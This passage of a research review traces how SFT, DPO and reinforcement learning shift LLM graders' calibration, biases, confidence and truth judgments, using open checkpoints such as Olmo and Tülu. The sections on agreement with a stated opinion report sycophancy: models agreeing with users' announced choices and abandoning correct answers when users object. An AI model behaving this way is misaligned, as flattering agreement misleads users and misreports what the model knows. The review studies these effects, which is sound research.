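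*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) also found that tuning raised confidence in three pairs of models, with little change in accuracy. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 for GPT-4o, a commercial model.

Developers publish little evidence on whether their newest models have the same problem. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) read the technical reports or model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

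### Why researchers blame different stages

Zhu and colleagues blamed supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but several later results point to the stages after it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They compared the base Mistral 7B with a version after SFT and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

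*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on identical data using SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, while the other two made calibration worse. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), which includes a content-moderation dataset, found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than SFT did but left the model overconfident. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a calibration-aware form of fine-tuning, found that DPO had the worst calibration of the methods it compared.

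Nakkiran and colleagues explain the difference by what each method penalizes. Pretraining and SFT use cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of yes/no questions but right on only 60% of them. Its average loss is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, its loss would fall to 0.673. Training therefore pushes the model's confidence toward its accuracy, as long as the model can predict which answer it is likely to give.

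Rewarding correct answers, by contrast, encourages overconfidence. Suppose the evidence makes "harmful" 70% likely to be the right label, and a right label earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A grader earns 0.70 on average if it always answers "harmful", but only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if it gives that answer 70% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of "harmful" toward 100%, even though the evidence is no stronger. DPO also lacks the penalty that keeps confidence in line with accuracy, and in RLHF, reward models that favor confident-sounding answers can add to the problem.

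Under this theory, SFT could still cause overconfidence, because cross-entropy loss favors good calibration only on data like the training data. *Know When You're Wrong* trained on correct labels for its test tasks, so the loss directly favored good calibration on them. Zhu and colleagues trained on general assistant answers for three epochs (passes through the data) and tested on other tasks. They also started with a base model, while *Know When You're Wrong* started with a model that had already been through post-training and may have had overconfidence for SFT to reduce.

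Huang and colleagues followed one model through every stage of post-training, using the published checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open recipe applied to Llama 3.1 8B. The model's answers stayed about three tokens long throughout. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. As a share of all confident answers, they rose from 4% to 8%, 12% and 13%. In this recipe, SFT and DPO contributed about equally to the increase in that share, and RLVR added a little.

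Whether SFT appears to make a model more or less overconfident can depend on the measure. In the Zephyr models, which start from Mistral 7B, Huang and colleagues counted 186 confident errors in the base model, 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. SFT seems to have made this model more cautious, but its answers also grew from about 3 tokens to about 11, which may explain some of the drop. Full sentences contain words with many possible alternatives, which lower the average probability even when the model is certain of the fact.

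The researchers therefore also measured how spread out the probabilities were for the first token of the answer. By that measure, SFT had already made the model more certain. This evidence is weak too, because the first word of a full sentence is often something like "The", and the model's certainty about that word doesn't show how certain it is about the fact. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided both problems by grouping sampled answers by meaning. In their results, a closely related SFT model was much closer to the base model than to the DPO version.

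The evidence against DPO and reinforcement learning is therefore more consistent than the evidence against SFT, whose effect depends on the data. But tuned models are not always overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that they were underconfident on grade-school mathematics when they reasoned step by step. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the sampled answers differed from it.

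### Confidence stated in words

A grader can also state its confidence, either as a percentage or on a scale from "very low" to "very high". This is often the only option with commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities. Earlier research found that tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, so asking for it seemed like a simple solution.

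Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that all six tuned models they tested were worse calibrated when they stated their confidence as a percentage than when confidence was measured by the probability of the token "true". The researchers showed each model all four options of a question and asked about each in turn. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.11 to 0.65 for token probabilities and from 0.41 to 0.71 for stated percentages. The base models were also poor at stating percentages, with ECEs from 0.17 to 0.52, so tuning worsened an existing weakness.

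Models also state more confidence in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message. On average, confidence was higher for the assistant's answer by 16 points when measured by the "true" token, 18 as a percentage and 27 on the verbal scale. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. Only one option can be right, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% for the assistant's answers, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% for the user's.

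The researchers put every answer option in the assistant's turn, including the wrong ones, so the models had not chosen most of these answers. Placing an answer there was enough to raise the models' confidence in it. A grader that reads another model's answer in the user's message should avoid this extra confidence. A labeler is more exposed if it is asked how sure it is right after assigning a label, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the label as the user's instead.

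Models can also be poorly calibrated when they label data. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. On a dataset about humor in edited headlines, their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.33 and 0.27, respectively. On a dataset that rates how much dominance, or feeling of control, a text conveys, they were 0.62 and 0.45. The comparison includes no base models, so it can't show how much of the error comes from tuning.

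Adjusting the temperature, which worked in 2022, only partly corrected the overconfidence here. The best temperature reduced GPT-5-mini's ECE on the dominance ratings only from 0.62 to 0.35. Raising the temperature can't lower confidence below 50%, so the remaining gap suggests that the model was right only about 15% of the time.

### What overconfidence does to a grader's labels

Suppose a grader labels 1,000 posts and gets 110 of them wrong. The table shows its confidence when it is well calibrated and after its log-odds are multiplied by 2.5. The labels are the same in both cases.

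| Posts | Wrong labels | Confidence, well calibrated | Confidence, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 30 | 90% | 99.6% |
| 200 | 70 | 65% | 82% |

A team might use these labels to train another model, keeping only those with at least 95% confidence. With the calibrated grader, it keeps 500 labels, of which 10 are wrong. With the overconfident grader, it keeps 800, of which 40 are wrong. The error rate in the training data rises from 2% to 5%, although the cutoff is the same.

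Another common rule is to send a person every post that the grader labels with less than 80% confidence. Reviewers then receive 200 posts from the calibrated grader and can correct 70 of its 110 errors. They receive none from the overconfident grader, so all 110 errors remain. The empty review queue could easily make the grader seem to be doing well.

Developers can also train on the probabilities themselves, called soft labels, which are useful because they show which cases are doubtful. In the example, a 90% label becomes 99.6%, almost the same as a hard label of "harmful" or "harmless", and a 65% label becomes 82%. The new model therefore learns to assign high confidence to posts that the grader often gets wrong.

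Overconfidence also affects estimates of how common something is. Averaging a calibrated grader's probabilities can give a more accurate estimate than counting its labels, as in the earlier example. As the probabilities move toward 0 and 1, their average moves toward the share of positive labels, and this advantage disappears.

Some of these problems are easy to solve if the grader still ranks its labels correctly by confidence. Reviewers who always check the 200 labels with the lowest confidence, whatever the stated percentages, would find the same 70 errors with either grader. This fails if the grader gives most labels the same confidence, or if it has become as confident in its wrong labels as in its right ones.

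Huang and colleagues found signs of that more serious failure. They measured how much a model's repeated answers to a question differed in meaning, and used this to separate right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for tuned ones, where 0.5 is chance. When they sampled ten new answers to the questions that tuned models had confidently got wrong, 68% of the errors recurred with the same false name. A filter on uncertainty that kept 97% of Llama 3's right answers removed only 4.8% of its confident errors. These were small models answering questions about obscure facts, so a grader given the relevant text may do better. A team that relies on human review can check for this failure by having people label a random sample of the confident cases as well as the doubtful ones.

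## Which stage of training moves the judgment?

Finding which training stage changed a judgment requires a checkpoint from every stage, and few developers release them. Most of the evidence comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes these checkpoints for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3.

In these checkpoints, SFT often makes the first and largest change in judgment, although preference fine-tuning is usually suspected. DPO's share of the shift ranges from little to nearly all of it, depending on the preference data.

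Even a full set of checkpoints can't show whether the data or the training objective moved a judgment, because the two change together. A shift between the SFT and DPO checkpoints could come from the DPO objective or from the particular answers in the preference pairs. Only retraining with one held fixed can separate these causes. The available models are also few and closely related. OLMo 2 32B's post-training follows the Tülu 3 recipe, for example, so finding the same shift in both is weaker evidence than finding it in two unrelated models.

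### Whom a fact-checker believes

AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, tested whether a poster's job affects a model's verdict on a claim. They used claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, had rated. In each prompt, they showed a claim with an invented profile of the person who posted it and asked whether the claim was true or false. The profiles varied at random in job, age, gender, origin and other details.

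The researchers compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" to calculate a job gap, which is positive if the model leans more toward "False" when the poster is a service worker or manual laborer than when the poster is an accountant, executive or physician. In signal detection terms, such a model has different thresholds for different speakers. The researchers measured the gap on the z scale used for d', where 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points if the two answers are about equally likely.

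Training also changes how details irrelevant to the truth affect a model's judgments. In one case, the effect of an emoji showing the poster's favorite color changed by 0.029, as much as the job effects the researchers were looking for. They therefore gave each poster a random favorite color, star sign, season and pet, and measured how much the effects of these details drifted between the base and final checkpoints. They counted a change in the job gap as real only if it was too large for this drift and ordinary sampling error to explain.

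The job gap passed this test in two of six model families. It rose by 0.021 in Tülu 3 70B and by 0.023 in OLMo 2 32B, both of which use the Tülu 3 recipe. It did not pass in the families post-trained by Meta, Alibaba or Mistral. The sixth family, Google's Gemma 3, failed a check on whether its verdicts reliably reflected a poster's record of false posts.

The most informative comparison is between Tülu 3 70B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, because both start from the same base model. The gap rose by 0.021 in Tülu 3 and fell by 0.002 in Llama 3.1 Instruct, so the training recipe must explain the difference. The contrast with other developers' models is less clear, because two of those families had increases of 0.011 and 0.012. These increases were too uncertain to count, but they are not obviously different from Tülu 3's.

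All of these effects are smaller than one percentage point. Meanwhile, every family became better at telling true claims from false ones. In OLMo 2 32B, the average distance between the model's answers to false and true claims grew from 0.79 to 1.46, on the same scale as the job gap. A developer who checked only this distance would have seen a clear improvement and no sign of the new bias.

In Tülu 3 70B, the job gap had risen by a total of 0.012 after SFT, 0.016 after DPO and 0.021 by the end, so more than half of the change came at SFT. For OLMo 2 32B, the researchers ran a stricter test on 400 new claims, with four versions of each poster that differed only in a job phrase such as "line cook" or "CPA at a regional firm". The gap was −0.009 in the base model, +0.010 after SFT and +0.014 in the final model. This means the base model was slightly more lenient toward lower-status posters,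 and the model was slightly harsher toward them after SFT.

The suspicion hardly shows in the verdicts. At every stage, only about 2% of the pairs of posters received different verdicts on the same claim. In the base model, these differences favored lower-status posters by a net 0.9 percentage points, and after training they were about even. For a user who sees only "true" or "false", training mostly removed a small leniency toward lower-status posters. The effect in OLMo 2 also depended on how the profile presented the job. When the job appeared in a labeled field instead of a natural-sounding bio, the gap rose by only 0.001 in OLMo 2, compared with 0.032 in Tülu 3 70B.

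### How the reversal happens inside OLMo 2

SFT could have made the model attend more to jobs, or it could have changed what the model infers from a job. To find out which, AlDahoul and Zaki recorded the model's internal activations at the point where it answers. They averaged the activations separately for the lower-status and higher-status versions of the posters, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space that represents status.

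Simple classifiers could identify the poster's status from the activations almost perfectly at every stage. The status signal did not get stronger with training, but its effect on the answer reversed. When the researchers pushed the activations toward lower status, the base model moved toward "true" (−0.010) and the final model moved toward "false" (+0.012). These shifts were close to the actual job gaps of −0.009 and +0.014.

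The effect of the push had already reversed to +0.005 after SFT, and it grew to +0.009 after DPO and +0.011 in the final model. DPO and RLVR therefore strengthened a link that SFT had created, although the behavior changed little after SFT. This evidence is fairly strong for one model. An exploratory run narrowly failed its planned test but suggested a pattern, which the researchers turned into specific predictions that all held on the 400 new claims.

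The researchers searched all 866,138 SFT conversations but could not find the training data responsible. They found few claims attributed to someone with a named job, and no source of conversations paired lower-status jobs with doubtful replies. Many examples probably each contribute a little to the effect. Confirming that any particular data contributes would require retraining the model without it.

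Commercial models do not seem to share the bias. In October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on the same kind of matched posters. None doubted lower-status posters more. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly lenient toward them, by 0.62 points on a 100-point scale. All seven doubted posters more if they had a record of false posts, so the models were not ignoring the profiles. But without the base checkpoints, nobody outside these companies can tell whether training removed a bias or never created one.

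### Choosing between job applicants

SFT also had the largest effect on a hiring decision. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had the base and tuned versions of ten models choose which of two applicants to interview. They changed one applicant's name to signal race and gender, and the graduation date to signal an age of 22–35 or 45–58, but kept the skills and job title the same.

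Post-training lowered an older applicant's chance of selection relative to a younger applicant's by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The shift went against older applicants in eight of the ten models. A similar shift appeared when the models rated applicants from 1 to 10 instead of choosing one, but it was only 0.075 points.

The researchers tested one of the models, Olmo 3 32B, at every stage of training. SFT roughly doubled the penalty for being older, from 5.1 percentage points in the base model to 10.1. The later stages barely changed it, leaving it at 9.4 after DPO and 9.3 at the end.

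SFT also made the model respond more strongly to how well an applicant's skills matched the job. The estimated effect rose from 1.30 to 1.94 after SFT and to 2.27 after DPO. A small preference for applicants with distinctively Black names, 2.0 percentage points in the base model, disappeared at SFT. SFT therefore improved the use of relevant evidence, removed one bias and doubled another. A single "bias" score would have hidden much of this. Bone and colleagues caution that these results come from only one model.

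### Agreement with a stated opinion

People often reveal the verdict they want when they ask a model to evaluate something. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) measured how this affects 106 models, using 20 everyday decisions such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The models could answer only "yes" or "no". Parikh asked about both options in every decision so that a model's own preference between them would cancel out.

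These questions have no right answers, so a rise in agreement means the model has become more willing to say yes, not that it has lost knowledge. When the user announced a choice ("I've settled on Luna") before asking whether it was the better one, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and rose in 105 of the 106 models.

Parikh then repeated the test on open checkpoints. In Olmo 3.1 32B, announcing a choice raised agreement by 19 points in both the base model and the SFT checkpoint, by 42 points after DPO, and by 36 points after reinforcement learning. This is some of the clearest evidence that preference fine-tuning strengthens the effect.

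In the smaller models, most of the increase came at SFT. In Olmo 3 7B, the effect went from −1 to +13 at SFT and reached +18 at DPO. In Tülu 3 8B, it went from +2 to +20 at SFT and reached +24 at DPO. The margins of error range from about 5 to 14 points, so the smaller models' increases at DPO could be noise, but the 32B model's increase at DPO is too large to dismiss as noise.

Post-training also made the models sensitive to how sure the user sounded. No base checkpoint reliably distinguished "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" from "Luna is the better choice, right?" In the final checkpoints of all four open pipelines Parikh tested, the tentative version drew 10 to 28 points more agreement than the confident one.

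Commercial models show the same preference for tentative users, but many also agree less with a statement ending in "right?" than with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?". The difference was 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the open checkpoints, adding "right?" either raised agreement or made no clear difference. Parikh suggests that commercial developers may use a training step that the open recipes lack. If so, the open checkpoints may be a poor guide to how some judgments change in commercial models.

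### Separating the data from the objective

The best evidence on what DPO itself contributes comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. The researchers asked models factual questions they could answer correctly, then had the user object that the answer was wrong. Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, with little change after RLVR.

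Most of the increase came from the half of the preference data in which answers from Qwen3 32B are preferred to answers from Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Retraining the SFT checkpoint on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When the labels were swapped so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, with the same texts and objective, the retrained model gave in only 0.6% of the time.

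The size of the increase also depends on the training objective. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other methods that contrast preferred with rejected answers produced at least as much as DPO. Contrastive training seems to amplify whatever distinguishes the two sets of answers, including traits that nobody meant to teach. A later section covers why this happens even when the answers look neutral.

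Tülu 3 8B's developers had a GPT model pick the preferred answers from those of a pool of models, and in the official checkpoints DPO slightly reduced how often the model gave in. When the researchers replaced those answers with pairs from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled that rate. A developer could therefore conclude that DPO protects against this kind of agreement or that it causes it, depending on whether they saw only the official Tülu checkpoints or only Olmo 3.

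### A tilt toward harmless outcomes

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found another shift that appears at DPO in one pipeline but not in another. In each prompt, a user says a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the model should perform, a harmless one, such as planning a statistics study schedule, or a harmful one, such as planning a terrorist attack. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result, and the model predicts the next word.

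The coin is fair, so "heads" and "tails" should be equally likely. Nguyen subtracted the probability of the harmful outcome from the probability of the harmless one and averaged the result over 400 prompts. The prompts balanced the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each. A model with no tilt would score 0.

Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct scored about +0.10 as a base model, and SFT hardly changed the score. After DPO it scored about +0.40, meaning it gave the harmless outcome a 70% chance on average. RLVR left this score almost unchanged. Olmo 3 32B Think, the reasoning version, went through the same three stages and stayed near the base model's score throughout.

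Nguyen attributes the difference to the preference data. The Instruct pairs compare chat responses, so the model learns from them which assistant behavior is better. The Think pairs contrast a strong model's work on reasoning tasks with a weak model's, so the model mostly learns what good reasoning looks like. If this explanation is right, a model learns to favor harmless outcomes by training on data about how an assistant should behave, and would not learn this from DPO on other data.

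The explanation is plausible but untested. About half of the Instruct pairs also contrast a strong model with a weak one, so this contrast alone can't explain the difference between the pipelines. The pipelines also use different SFT data. A cleaner test would start from one SFT checkpoint and train it separately on each set of pairs.

SFT also changed the model internally in a way that the output score doesn't show, so a training stage may change how a model reaches its answers without changing the answers. Nguyen converted the activations at each layer into a prediction, as if the model had stopped there. In the base model, the tilt reached +0.31 in the later layers, and the last few layers mostly canceled it. SFT removed most of this internal tilt. DPO then created a larger one, of about +0.60, much of which remained in the output.

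Fine-tuning on other data can reduce or reverse the tilt. In Qwen 2.5 14B, it fell from +0.62 to +0.11 after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell to −0.17 after the same kind of training. None of the training examples involved coin flips or harmful requests from users.

The coin-flip result is relevant to labelers because the preference for harmless tasks affected what the model expected a user to write. Post-training normally teaches a model only what to write in its own replies. However, predicting a coin flip is different from grading, and Nguyen did not test whether models with a larger tilt label harmful content differently.

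### Answers that narrow and stereotypes that stay

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, measured how often a model repeats one answer when many would be acceptable. They wrote 4,442 open-ended prompts of the form "Choose a random popular butterfly" and sampled 30 answers to each. They counted a prompt as biased if the same answer appeared at least 20 times. After SFT, for example, Olmo 3 7B chose the monarch butterfly all 30 times.

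The share of biased prompts was 17.8% for the base version of Olmo 3 7B, 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after RLVR. The largest increase came with SFT, and the share rose further at each later stage. These figures measure how concentrated a model's answers are, so 51.5% doesn't mean that half of the model's judgments are unfair or wrong.

Most of the added concentration depended on the wording. Vo and colleagues put each question into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and checked whether the favorite answer returned. Preferences that persisted across these situations covered 9.8% of the prompts in the base model and 12.6% in the final one, while those that did not persist rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. This would be a reason to test a grader with several versions of a prompt before concluding that it has a fixed favorite score. The narrowing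 resembles the clustering of scores around 8, but the researchers did not ask their models to rate anything.

Some biases hardly change during post-training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they fit a stereotype, such as one that calls a nationality lazy and one that calls it diligent, and counted how often a model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. OLMo 2 1B did so for 58.8% of the pairs before post-training, 59.1% after SFT, 59.9% after DPO and 59.7% at the end of post-training. The margin of error is about 2.4 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

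The preference had formed much earlier, rising from 46% in the untrained model to 58% within the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was learning basic language skills. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers should address such biases in pretraining instead of relying on post-training to remove them.

This is compatible with the shifts in fact-checking and hiring. The stereotype test compares the probabilities of two sentences without having the model judge anything, so it can't detect a change in how the model uses an association when it gives a verdict. In OLMo 2 32B, for example, the internal signal for a poster's status stayed much the same while its effect on the verdict reversed.

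### Is preference tuning to blame?

The table lists the results by stage. "Final" means after reinforcement learning.

| Study | Judgment | Model | Base / SFT / DPO / final | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlDahoul and Zaki | Extra doubt of lower-status posters, change since base | Tülu 3 70B | 0 / +0.012 / +0.016 / +0.021 | SFT |
| Bone and colleagues | Effect of being older on selection, in points | Olmo 3 32B | −5.1 / −10.1 / −9.4 / −9.3 | SFT |
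| Parikh | Extra agreement with an announced choice, in points | Olmo 3.1 32B | +19 / +19 / +42 / +36 | DPO |
| Parikh | Extra agreement with an announced choice, in points | Tülu 3 8B | +2 / +20 / +24 / +24 | SFT |
| *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* | Correct answers dropped when the user objects | Olmo 3 7B | not tested / 12% / 32% / similar | DPO |
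| Nguyen | Tilt toward the harmless outcome | Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | +0.10 / similar / +0.40 / similar | DPO |
| Nguyen | Tilt toward the harmless outcome | Olmo 3 32B Think | near base throughout | None |
| Vo and colleagues | Prompts with one dominant answer | Olmo 3 7B | 17.8% / 35.8% / 46.2% / 51.5% | SFT |
| Yahia and colleagues | Preference for the stereotyped sentence | OLMo 2 1B | 58.8% / 59.1% / 59.9% / 59.7% | None |

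SFT made the largest change in several of these tests, so the common claim that preference tuning distorts a model's judgment is too broad. In those tests, skipping DPO would have left most of the shift in place. Confident errors in Tülu 3 8B, described earlier, also began to increase at SFT. The evidence against DPO is strongest for agreement with users and the tilt toward harmless outcomes. Even there, the results from the swapped labels and the Think pipeline suggest that the content of the preference data matters more than the training stage.

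SFT's share may be somewhat overstated, because SFT also teaches a model to answer in the requested form. In Parikh's test, the base version of Tülu 3 8B gave a clear "yes" or "no" only 51% of the time, compared with 90% after SFT, so some of the apparent change in its agreement could come from clearer answers. The fact-checking result is less affected by this problem, since every checkpoint put at least 97% of its probability on the words for "true" and "false".

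None of these studies measured the sensitivity and criterion of a harmful-content labeler at each stage, so they can't show which stage made Zephyr so lenient on offensive tweets. They also rely mostly on one institute's training recipes. A team that uses an open model as a labeler can test the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints on its own labeled examples, since the final checkpoint is usually the most capable assistant but may not have the threshold the team needs.

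## Does the model lose the information or report it differently?

Post-training mostly changes how a model uses the information in a text when it answers, not whether it has that information. In several tests, a model's internal activations separated two classes very well while its answers separated them poorly or ranked them backwards. A team with an inaccurate grader may be able to bring out information the model still has by using a better prompt or a few labeled examples, but these can't restore information the model has lost.

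### Linear probes

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in one of these lists by a weight and adds up the results. To build a probe, researchers run labeled texts through the model, record the activations, and find the probe's weights that best predict the labels, without changing the model. They then test the probe on new texts.

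If the probe works on new texts, the activations contain the information in an easily extracted form, but this doesn't prove that the model uses it. A probe may rely on something trivial, such as text length, so careful researchers compare it with classifiers that use only the text and with probes trained on shuffled labels.

### Who wrote the text?

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' answers in six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their tuned versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were 300 chat messages of 25 words each, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study and never published them, so the models could not have memorized them.

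Many models gave nearly every text the same label, so their yes/no answers were of little use for this comparison. Laubrock instead used the log-odds of "AI" against "human" for each text, averaged over both orders of the two options, and calculated d' from how well these log-odds ranked AI texts above human texts. A negative d' means that human texts tended to get the higher log-odds.

The table shows d' for the base model, then the tuned model, both with the same plain prompt. The last row gives the median for the probes.

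| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | +0.48 → −0.34 | +0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → +0.07 | +1.64 → +0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | +0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → +0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | +0.07 → −0.07 | +0.43 → −0.04 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | +0.60 → +0.04 | +0.01 → +0.39 |
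| Probes | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |

The probes separated the classes well in every model, but most of the answers were near or below chance. A classifier using only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so ordinary differences in vocabulary and style were enough to tell the texts apart.

Post-training lowered d' in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The average change across the six model families was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. Two other wordings of the prompt gave similar results, and the average change over all three wordings was −0.29. The individual results are less dependable, because only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with every wording.

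Most of the change happened during SFT. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at SFT and ended at −0.44. Apertus, an open Swiss model, fell from +0.43 to −0.04 and stayed near zero. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 was one exception, since it got worse on the chats only at DPO.

### Why a different threshold can't reverse the order

A threshold shift adds the same amount to every text's log-odds. Suppose a model gives a human text log-odds of −3 for "AI" and an AI text −4, so it labels both "human". Adding 3.5 to each gives +0.5 and −0.5, so the model labels the human text "AI" and the AI text "human". The human text keeps the higher log-odds whatever constant is added.

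On the newspaper segments, tuned Qwen3 tended to rank human texts as more likely to be AI than the AI texts. Its d' of −1.01 means that a randomly chosen AI text would have higher log-odds of "AI" than a randomly chosen human text only about 24% of the time. A bias toward answering "human" could explain missed AI texts, but not this ranking.

The models must instead have based their answers on features they associated with the wrong kind of author. In the chats, most of the tuned models treated long words, adjectives, nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI. But in this collection, the students' messages had more long words and adjectives, while the AI messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. Laubrock suggests the models apply an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal, but could not test this directly. OLMo 2 doesn't fit the explanation, because after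 SFT it weighted these features the other way and judged the chats slightly better.

A model can rank texts below chance because it applies one rule to every kind of text. The features that mark a newspaper segment as AI-written can mark a group chat as human-written, so the same rule can rank the newspaper segments correctly and the chats backwards. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, probes trained on the newspaper segments also ranked the chats backwards. A ranking below chance therefore doesn't mean that the model has a general signal for AI authorship and reverses it.

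Labeled examples partly fixed the problem. With 16 in the prompt, d' clearly rose in 8 of 11 tests on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. Tuned models still did worse than their base versions in all five comparisons Laubrock made. On the chats, for example, Gemma 3 4B had a d' of +0.48 before tuning and −0.27 after.

Other gaps between probes and answers do come from the threshold for answering "yes". Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3 0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half the conclusions were invalid, but the model answered "yes" all 1,200 times because its log-odds of "yes" were always above zero. Those log-odds still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an area under the ROC curve of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for a probe of the model's activations. Moving the threshold raised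 accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the activations.

The base version of the same model already answered "yes" nearly every time, so preference training did not create this offset. It is unclear whether post-training made it worse, because the two versions respond differently to the prompt format. Villuri and colleagues also found a case that no threshold could fix. When they replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, the larger Qwen3 4B ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards for one order of the options, with an area of 0.03.

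A probe is therefore most informative when compared with the model's log-odds. If the log-odds rank the cases well, the threshold is the main problem. If only the probe does, the model has information that its answer doesn't use. If neither does, the information may be missing, although a linear probe can also miss information stored nonlinearly.

### Telling the model how common AI texts are

Laubrock also tested whether the models adjust correctly when the prompt states how many of the texts are AI-written. The stated share was 20%, 50% or 80%. By Bayes' rule, an ideal observer adds the log-odds of the stated share to the log-odds from the text itself. Going from 20% to 80% should therefore raise the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text:

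ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The ideal shift is 2.77 nats (the unit for logarithms to base e). If the evidence within a text is evenly balanced, this shift would raise the probability of "AI" from 20% to 80%.

The base models moved too little, by 0.18 to 1.40 nats. The smallest of these shifts, centered on 50%, would raise the probability from 48% to 52%. Five of the six tuned models moved too much, by 3.67 to 10.93 nats. The largest of these shifts, also centered on 50%, would raise the probability from 0.4% to 99.6%. The sixth tuned model, Olmo 3 Think, moved by 1.21 nats, about the same as its base model.

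Laubrock warns that tuned models give more extreme log-odds overall. Among texts of the same class, the standard deviation of the log-odds was 0.21 to 0.53 nats in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 nats in the tuned ones. If tuning scales up all log-odds, as in the earlier discussion of overconfidence, the stated share has a larger effect even if the model gives it no more weight relative to the text.

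Relative to this spread, the stated share moved the base models by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations and the tuned models by 2.0 to 5.3. Tuning still increased the relative effect in five of the six families, but by much less than it increased the raw effect. The increase also depended on the wording. When Laubrock retested three families with a sentence that named the human share first, tuning increased the relative effect only in Gemma 3 4B.

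The shift was nearly the same for every text in the base models but varied considerably between texts in the tuned models. A team that tells a tuned labeler "about 20% of these posts are harmful" therefore can't assume that this will change only the threshold, or change it by the right amount.

### A judgment that post-training repaired

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements. Laubrock asked the same models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. The statements came from a public dataset and formed 748 pairs, each with one true and one false statement. Probes on all six base models separated the pairs perfectly, which gives a d' of 4.54, the maximum for this number of pairs. The table shows d' for the models' answers.

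| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

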